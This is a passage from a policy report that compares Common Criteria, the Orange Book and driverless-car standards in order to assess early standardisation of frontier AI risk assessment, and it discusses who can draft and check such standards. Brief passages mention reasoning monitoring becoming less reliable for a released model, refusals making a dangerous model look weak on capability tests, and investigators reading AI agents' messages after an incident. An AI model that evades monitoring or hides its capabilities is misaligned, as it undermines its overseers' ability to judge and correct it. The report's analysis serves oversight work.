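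Common Criteria evaluation is slow and expensive. UT Austin's lecture slides *Common Criteria Evaluations* put level 2 at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and level 4 at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. Laboratory officials told the US Congress's audit office that companies also need about six months to prepare the documents (GAO, 2006).

A high assurance level is easy to misread because it describes how thoroughly a product's security claims were checked, not how much they covered. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of a version of Windows that reached level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. *Chain of trust* (2024) describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed a secure network connection. The GAO found that a maker could drop a faulty feature from the evaluation and still get a certificate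 for the rest of the product. If frontier developers could choose which claims an auditor checked, they could likewise leave out a model's weakest safeguard.

The American scheme has since dropped the levels. Every product of a given type must now meet the same protection profile and go through the same published tests. In 2014 the scheme also stopped evaluating whole operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main purpose, because the benefit did not justify the cost. Patel points out that fixed tests make products comparable, which is hard with levels, but remove the option of deeper checking.

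### A certificate for last year's version

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the maker issues a security update, customers can either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known flaw. In the GAO's survey, 10 agencies complained that the products on the approved list were not the latest versions.

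The scheme has a shortcut for small changes, called assurance continuity. The maker describes what has changed and argues that the old evaluation still applies, much as a developer does under the Code's clause on "similarly safe" models. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 of these updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. In other cases, the maker said that a flaw lay outside the certified part of the product, but gave its reasons in a report that the public cannot see. The shortcut saves effort, but outsiders cannot judge whether the old evidence still holds, so a frontier standard with a similar clause should require developers to show their comparison to an independent reviewer.

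Frontier models would strain this system further. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of one release every ten weeks, the company would make five to ten releases during a single level 4 evaluation. Patel adds that evaluators work through lists, such as the encryption methods a router claims to support, but nobody can list everything a trained model might do. He suggests certifying the process that produces the software and checking samples of the results, but says no scheme has yet made this workable.

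### Whether certified products were more secure

People who run security evaluations can show that the evaluations find mistakes. American officials told the GAO that nearly every product had flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found errors in the documentation of all 90 products it had tested. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, quotes a security specialist who was sure that evaluation made products more secure but doubted that it was worth the money. Yet the GAO found that nobody had measured the evaluation scheme's effect.

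According to Lipner, once independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, it became clear that certified products fared no better under attack than uncertified ones.

Janovsky and colleagues made the largest attempt to measure the effect of the assurance levels. They collected 5,356 certificates and used software to match the products with a public vulnerability database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of the certificates, which is a minimum because the database is incomplete. They left out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database.

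Products certified at higher levels had almost as many known vulnerabilities as those at lower levels, with a correlation of -0.02 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. Their vulnerabilities were less severe on average, with a correlation of -0.28. This suggests that closer checking may prevent some of the worst mistakes, although companies that pay for a higher level may already be more careful. About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of these may be false matches, because the matching software ignored small differences between versions, but evaluators are supposed to search for publicly known vulnerabilities.

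Even evaluations at the highest levels missed serious problems. Researchers found that certified security chips, including some used in identity cards, had a weakness called ROCA that let attackers work out secret keys. Patel also describes a certified card-payment terminal that researchers defeated with a small hole in the case and a paperclip. He thinks such failures happen partly because the maker chooses and pays the laboratory. Frontier developers would probably pay their auditors too.

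Europe has nevertheless kept the Common Criteria. The EU's own scheme, EUCC, opened for certificates in February 2025, and France issued the first two that April, according to *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The scheme is voluntary, but the older national schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026, as the evaluation company atsec explains in *One year of EUCC*. An early standard can therefore survive for decades without good evidence that it works, partly because governments and companies value having one certificate that everybody accepts.

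### Car safety before and after machine learning

ISO 26262, published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers first list what could go wrong, such as an airbag going off on a motorway. They rate how badly each problem could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could regain control. The ratings give a level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development and testing. For random hardware failures, the standard suggests numerical targets, such as fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at level D. Manufacturers can estimate these rates because they have long records of how often components fail. For software, the standard mostly prescribes working methods.

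Those methods assume that engineers can write down what a program must do, turn each requirement into code and test the code against the requirement. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so engineers train a model on examples instead. Reviewing the code reveals little about how the model will behave, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. The model can also make a deadly mistake even when no part has failed. A rating based on how easily the driver could regain control makes little sense in a driverless car.

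ISO addressed mistakes that driving systems make without any fault in a separate standard, ISO 21448. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. Under the standard, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous, reduce the danger in the known ones, and search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of. ISO first issued it as a publicly available specification in 2019, mainly for systems that assist a human driver. Engineers had three years to use that version before the full standard, which covers more highly automated cars, followed in 2022.

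Underwriters Laboratories went further in 2020 with UL 4600, which covers fully autonomous products. The developer must write a safety case, and the standard supplies long lists of hazards and questions the case must address. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. UL 4600 sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles, but it requires the developer to choose measurements that would show, after release, that part of the argument was wrong. For example, if the case relies on the car almost never mistaking a cyclist for a signpost, the developer has to keep counting those mistakes on the road.

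ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI components in road vehicles. It covers how to choose and check training data, specify what the component should do, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. It came 13 years after ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and is still only a publicly available specification. Even in an industry used to safety standards, committees took that long to agree on a first international text about AI in cars, a much narrower subject than general-purpose models.

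### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules come in two closely related texts because some countries approve cars before sale and others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, prove that their simulators and other test environments are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting on cars after sale. Each car must have a data recorder, and the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

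The rules do not set a pass mark for that last requirement. A co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the meetings from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The authorities therefore have to judge whether each manufacturer's argument is convincing.

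Governments began preparing the rules about ten years earlier, but Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports only two years of intensive drafting. People who want to wait before standardising frontier AI risk assessment can argue that drafting went quickly because the technology had matured and the groundwork was done. People who want to start now can answer that government experts did much of that groundwork together, in the forum that later adopted the rules.

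The text also left some of the hardest work for later. UNECE was still drafting its guide to what the rules mean and what evidence manufacturers should provide, the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which was due for further discussion in September, three months after the adoption. China plans more detailed national requirements. The international motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of a framework and warned against treating them as proof that the technology is safe (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). But this approach has an advantage over the Orange Book's, because officials are writing the interpretations together before authorities have to decide many cases.

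### What miles can prove

Driverless cars also produce evidence about outcomes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November.

An 82 percent reduction in injury crashes over 270 million miles would be hard to attribute to chance. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over that distance, and the reduction would leave about 194. With that many crashes, chance would move the result by only two or three percentage points. The larger uncertainty is Waymo's own choice of which human drivers and roads to use for comparison. Outsiders can challenge that choice with other crash records, and American regulators have been collecting reports of crashes involving automated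 cars since 2021.

Deaths are rarer, so the evidence about them is weaker. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, or about three in 270 million. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would have shown only that its true rate was probably below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the human average.

The method does not work for catastrophes. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 percent a year without AI, and a model raises it to 2 percent. The chance of ten years without a pandemic is 90 percent without the model and 82 percent with it. Ten years without a pandemic would therefore be only weak evidence that the model had not doubled the risk, and if a pandemic did occur, the evidence would have come too late.

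### What each side may infer

The Orange Book supports the Commission's caution about technical requirements. Leading experts wrote it, but they were wrong about what customers needed and how people would use computers. Companies kept paying for B1 evaluations through most of the 1990s, after it was clear that commercial customers did not want the labels. The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book about 16 years after it was published. A harmonised standard with similar mistakes would do more damage, because developers who followed it would also have the presumption of conformity until the committee corrected it.

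Supporters of an early start can reply that the later standards depended on the earlier ones. ITSEC addressed a weakness that people found only by using the Orange Book, and the Common Criteria drew on both. Security specialists in different countries now mean the same thing by a protection profile and accept one another's test results. In the car industry, ISO 21448 could focus on errors that occur without a fault because ISO 26262 had already defined the faults. Frontier developers have no such shared vocabulary for thresholds, and a first standard could supply one even if a second had to replace its methods.

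The driving standards fit the middle position best. Committees standardised procedures and required a safety argument years before outcome data existed, and they set numbers only where records already existed, as with hardware failures. The history of computer security complicates this pattern a little. The American scheme moved from broad judgements to narrow, repeatable tests, but these check only whether a product meets the requirements in its profile. After four decades, there is still no numerical measure of how secure a whole operating system is. A frontier AI committee that begins with process clauses should therefore not promise that pass marks will follow.

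Frontier models also differ from cars in ways that make a safety case harder to write and check. A manufacturer can limit a driverless car to certain streets and weather, and can stop the fleet if something goes wrong. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, and a developer that has published the model's parameters cannot recall them. Misuse is closer to computer security than to driving, because criminals look for cases the developer overlooked, whereas pedestrians and other drivers mostly try to avoid a crash.

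One advantage of computer security is that thousands of outsiders look for mistakes. Anyone can buy a certified router and attack it at home without hurting anybody. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how the field learned to use this help. Researchers report a flaw privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish it so that others can learn. These outsiders exposed the flaws that the official evaluations had missed. Outside researchers can often study an AI model only through its answers, and Hall and colleagues note that unclear company policies may put these researchers at risk for trying. Hardly anyone can safely test whether a model's advice on a dangerous virus would work. A frontier AI standard would therefore have fewer people to find its mistakes, unless it required developers to give qualified outsiders access.

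## Who has the expertise to write and check the standards

The people outside a standards committee who could find mistakes in a frontier AI standard are also the people the committee needs to write it. Both tasks require knowing how models behave under test, for instance how much a score rises when a model has better tools, and few people learn that without working on frontier models. Most people with that experience work for the developers, a few government institutes, or small specialist organisations such as METR and SecureBio.

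### Who tests models before release

Developers run most of the tests in their own reports and largely decide which outsiders see a model early. Three public bodies matter most to a European committee:

| Body | Resources | Access to unreleased models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff | By agreement with each company | None of its own, though other parts of government use its findings |
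| The American center (formerly CAISI) | About $15 million this year | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | None |
| EU AI Office | 36 people in its evaluation unit | Can demand access | Can order corrective measures and impose fines |

The British and American comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its American figure of $15 million includes half of a two-year federal loan, which the Associated Press's $10 million figure seems to leave out. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at a little under $90 million a year. The American agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

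These differences appear in developers' reports. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American center found. The center may have told the companies about problems they did not publish, but outsiders cannot know.

Voluntary access can also stop. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic was free to make both decisions and could reverse either.

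The American center has had trouble keeping the experts it hires. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had realised he once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned within about three months.

In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking two White House officials to let the center publish its research. The center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in mid-June, so the ban may not cover foreign models. But a European committee would mostly want the results for American models.

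### Who takes part in drafting

Some of the companies with the most relevant experience rarely take part in writing standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, who mostly discussed the international bodies, said that certain large technology companies had a lot of influence in them but OpenAI and several other frontier developers were largely absent. These developers have no tradition of writing standards and little reason to learn, since their models work without standards. A committee could therefore include many industry experts but nobody who has tested a leading model for dangerous abilities.

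The companies that do take part can spend more time on standards than civil society can. One interviewee compared 80 paid hours a week for corporate experts with barely five for civil society. Interviewees also said multinational companies place experts in several national committees. This helps them because each country has one vote at ISO and IEC.

The European Commission gave the European Ombudsman a more reassuring account of JTC 21. In a 2025 survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But headcount is a poor measure of influence. At the hours the interviewee mentioned, four full-time corporate experts would contribute 320 hours a week, while 60 civil society experts at five hours each would contribute 300. Few corporate experts can work 80 hours a week, but a handful would be enough to match a much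 larger civil society group. The "independents" may also include consultants with corporate clients.

Civil society has some formal influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU gives the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but this must cover their work on all standards. The money helps them attend meetings and read drafts, but they still cannot see how a company tested an unreleased model.

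Newcomers need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, so joining late is especially difficult. When six AI drafts fell behind in 2025, CEN-CENELEC had a small group of already active experts finish them. If it did the same with a delayed frontier AI standard, an institute that had only recently joined would miss the main drafting.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

People outside JTC 21 cannot easily find out who wrote what. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all current projects are confidential. Members who repeat what they heard in a meeting may not reveal who said it without that person's consent, unless it is in the official minutes. Even the Commission cannot look up the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each one.

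Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the Court of Justice's ruling on public access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

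European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho did not think the ruling settled the matter. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not considered whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November. The summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), records no maladministration. She found that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account during drafting and reviews the substance of the finished text. But she encouraged it to press those bodies to be more open and made several suggestions, announced on 27 November. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the standards bodies are private organisations that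 set their own rules.

Openness about who drafts the standard would be particularly useful for frontier AI. Suppose a draft allowed developers to run each test only once. Readers would judge that clause differently if they knew it came from a company with hundreds of tests to run before its next release. Confidentiality also helps, since a company's expert may be willing to admit that a test works badly only if nobody will quote the remark. Publishing members' names and employers, but not who said what, would keep most of that benefit.

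### Drafting with developers and without them

The Commission has to keep people with conflicts of interest out of its own expert groups. It told the Ombudsman that applying the same rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose technical knowledge it needs. Companies are also the main users of harmonised standards, so they can say whether a clause is workable.

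Martino Lena describes a good example of developers' knowledge of testing, from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refuses a task in a test of what it can do, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. A committee without developers might count refusals as failures, which would make a dangerous model look weak. But SecureBio, which is not a developer, also noticed that refusals were lowering newer models' scores on its own biology index.

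The argument against involving developers is that they may write their current practice into the standard. The same report on Astra says that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released it anyway and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Experts from OpenAI would have an interest in a monitoring clause that allowed this decision. If they and other companies kept opposing a stricter clause, the committee might not reach consensus on one.

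Martino Lena doubts that more experts would solve the problem, since they would still judge each model by criteria that its developer had set. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the choices developers make that are not purely technical, such as how to count refusals. Each company would then have to state what it chose in each case and why. A committee could use this record to learn how developers work without adopting their preferences. The AI Office would have to know what these choices are, but Martino Lena found her examples in public documents, so it could start with those.

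A committee needs developers more for some clauses than for others. It would struggle to write good rules on elicitation without people who have done it at a frontier company. It needs them much less when deciding how much risk is acceptable, because companies have an interest in that question but no special expertise.

### Building expertise outside the companies

Government institutes could supply some of the missing knowledge. Roberts and Ziosi found that two non-governmental groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, had formal links to the international AI committee, while the institutes' links appeared weak. UK AISI has a route into JTC 21 because the British standards body remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. If a company told the committee that a small token budget was enough for a cyber test, the institute's staff could compare that claim with their own results. But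 their agreements with developers might limit what they could reveal.

The American center is a less natural partner. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is also meant to help ensure American dominance of international standards. Its staff may give excellent technical advice, but a European committee would have to remember that their employer may not want the standard to be strict.

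The AI Office has also started to buy expertise. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it is part of a consortium led by FAR.AI, which won an EU contract to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Over three years, SecureBio will give the AI Office ready-made biological tests, write new ones, measure how well human experts do on them, and build the software to run them. The AI Office could then check a developer's claim with its own test instead of relying on the developer's description.

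The ready-made tests include SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 beat most virologists in 2025, so the new tests and the human comparisons will probably be more useful. The contract should end in early 2029, about a year before a standard requested now is likely to appear. The AI Office will need to keep the tests current after the contract ends.

The contract brings in few new experts. The consortium also includes GovAI, which has proposed a common standard for biological safeguards, and SaferAI, whose James Gealy leads preparatory work on a standard for the safety of AI models. The same few organisations could advise on the standard, build the tests and help the AI Office apply both. They are independent of the developers, which is important, but the Commission would have trouble finding a second opinion.

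Contractors who test a finished model see only what the company gives them. In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to its staff, systems and records. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the July incident did something similar. They could read the agents' messages, which no test of the released model would have shown, though OpenAI chose the dates they could examine.

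The European AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk and asked applicants about their experience of evaluating risks. This is an early step, since the workshop does not give anyone access to a company. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main developers to talks and called for international collaboration on testing, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

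Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A permanent team could watch tests and notice results that the company later left out of its report. But these teams would use up scarce staff, since placing three people at each of five companies would take 15 people, or about 40 percent of the AI Office's present evaluation unit. Over time a team might also come to see problems as the company does. The public would still have to trust the team's account, because most of what it saw would be confidential.

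The proposal is still only a proposal, and most frontier laboratories are outside the EU. Bede (2026, *Tanács Zoltán*) reported on 1 December that Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, had since called for an international agreement on the safe development of AI.

Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. It should help readers of a developer's report tell a thorough outside evaluation from one in which the developer limited access and controlled what the evaluator could publish. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can refuse those conditions and hire a less demanding evaluator.

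A harmonised standard could require conditions like these for any evaluation that counts as external. The committee would then have to address the Code's exception for companies that search properly and find no qualified evaluator. Otherwise a developer could reject every evaluator who asked for enough access and report that its search had failed.
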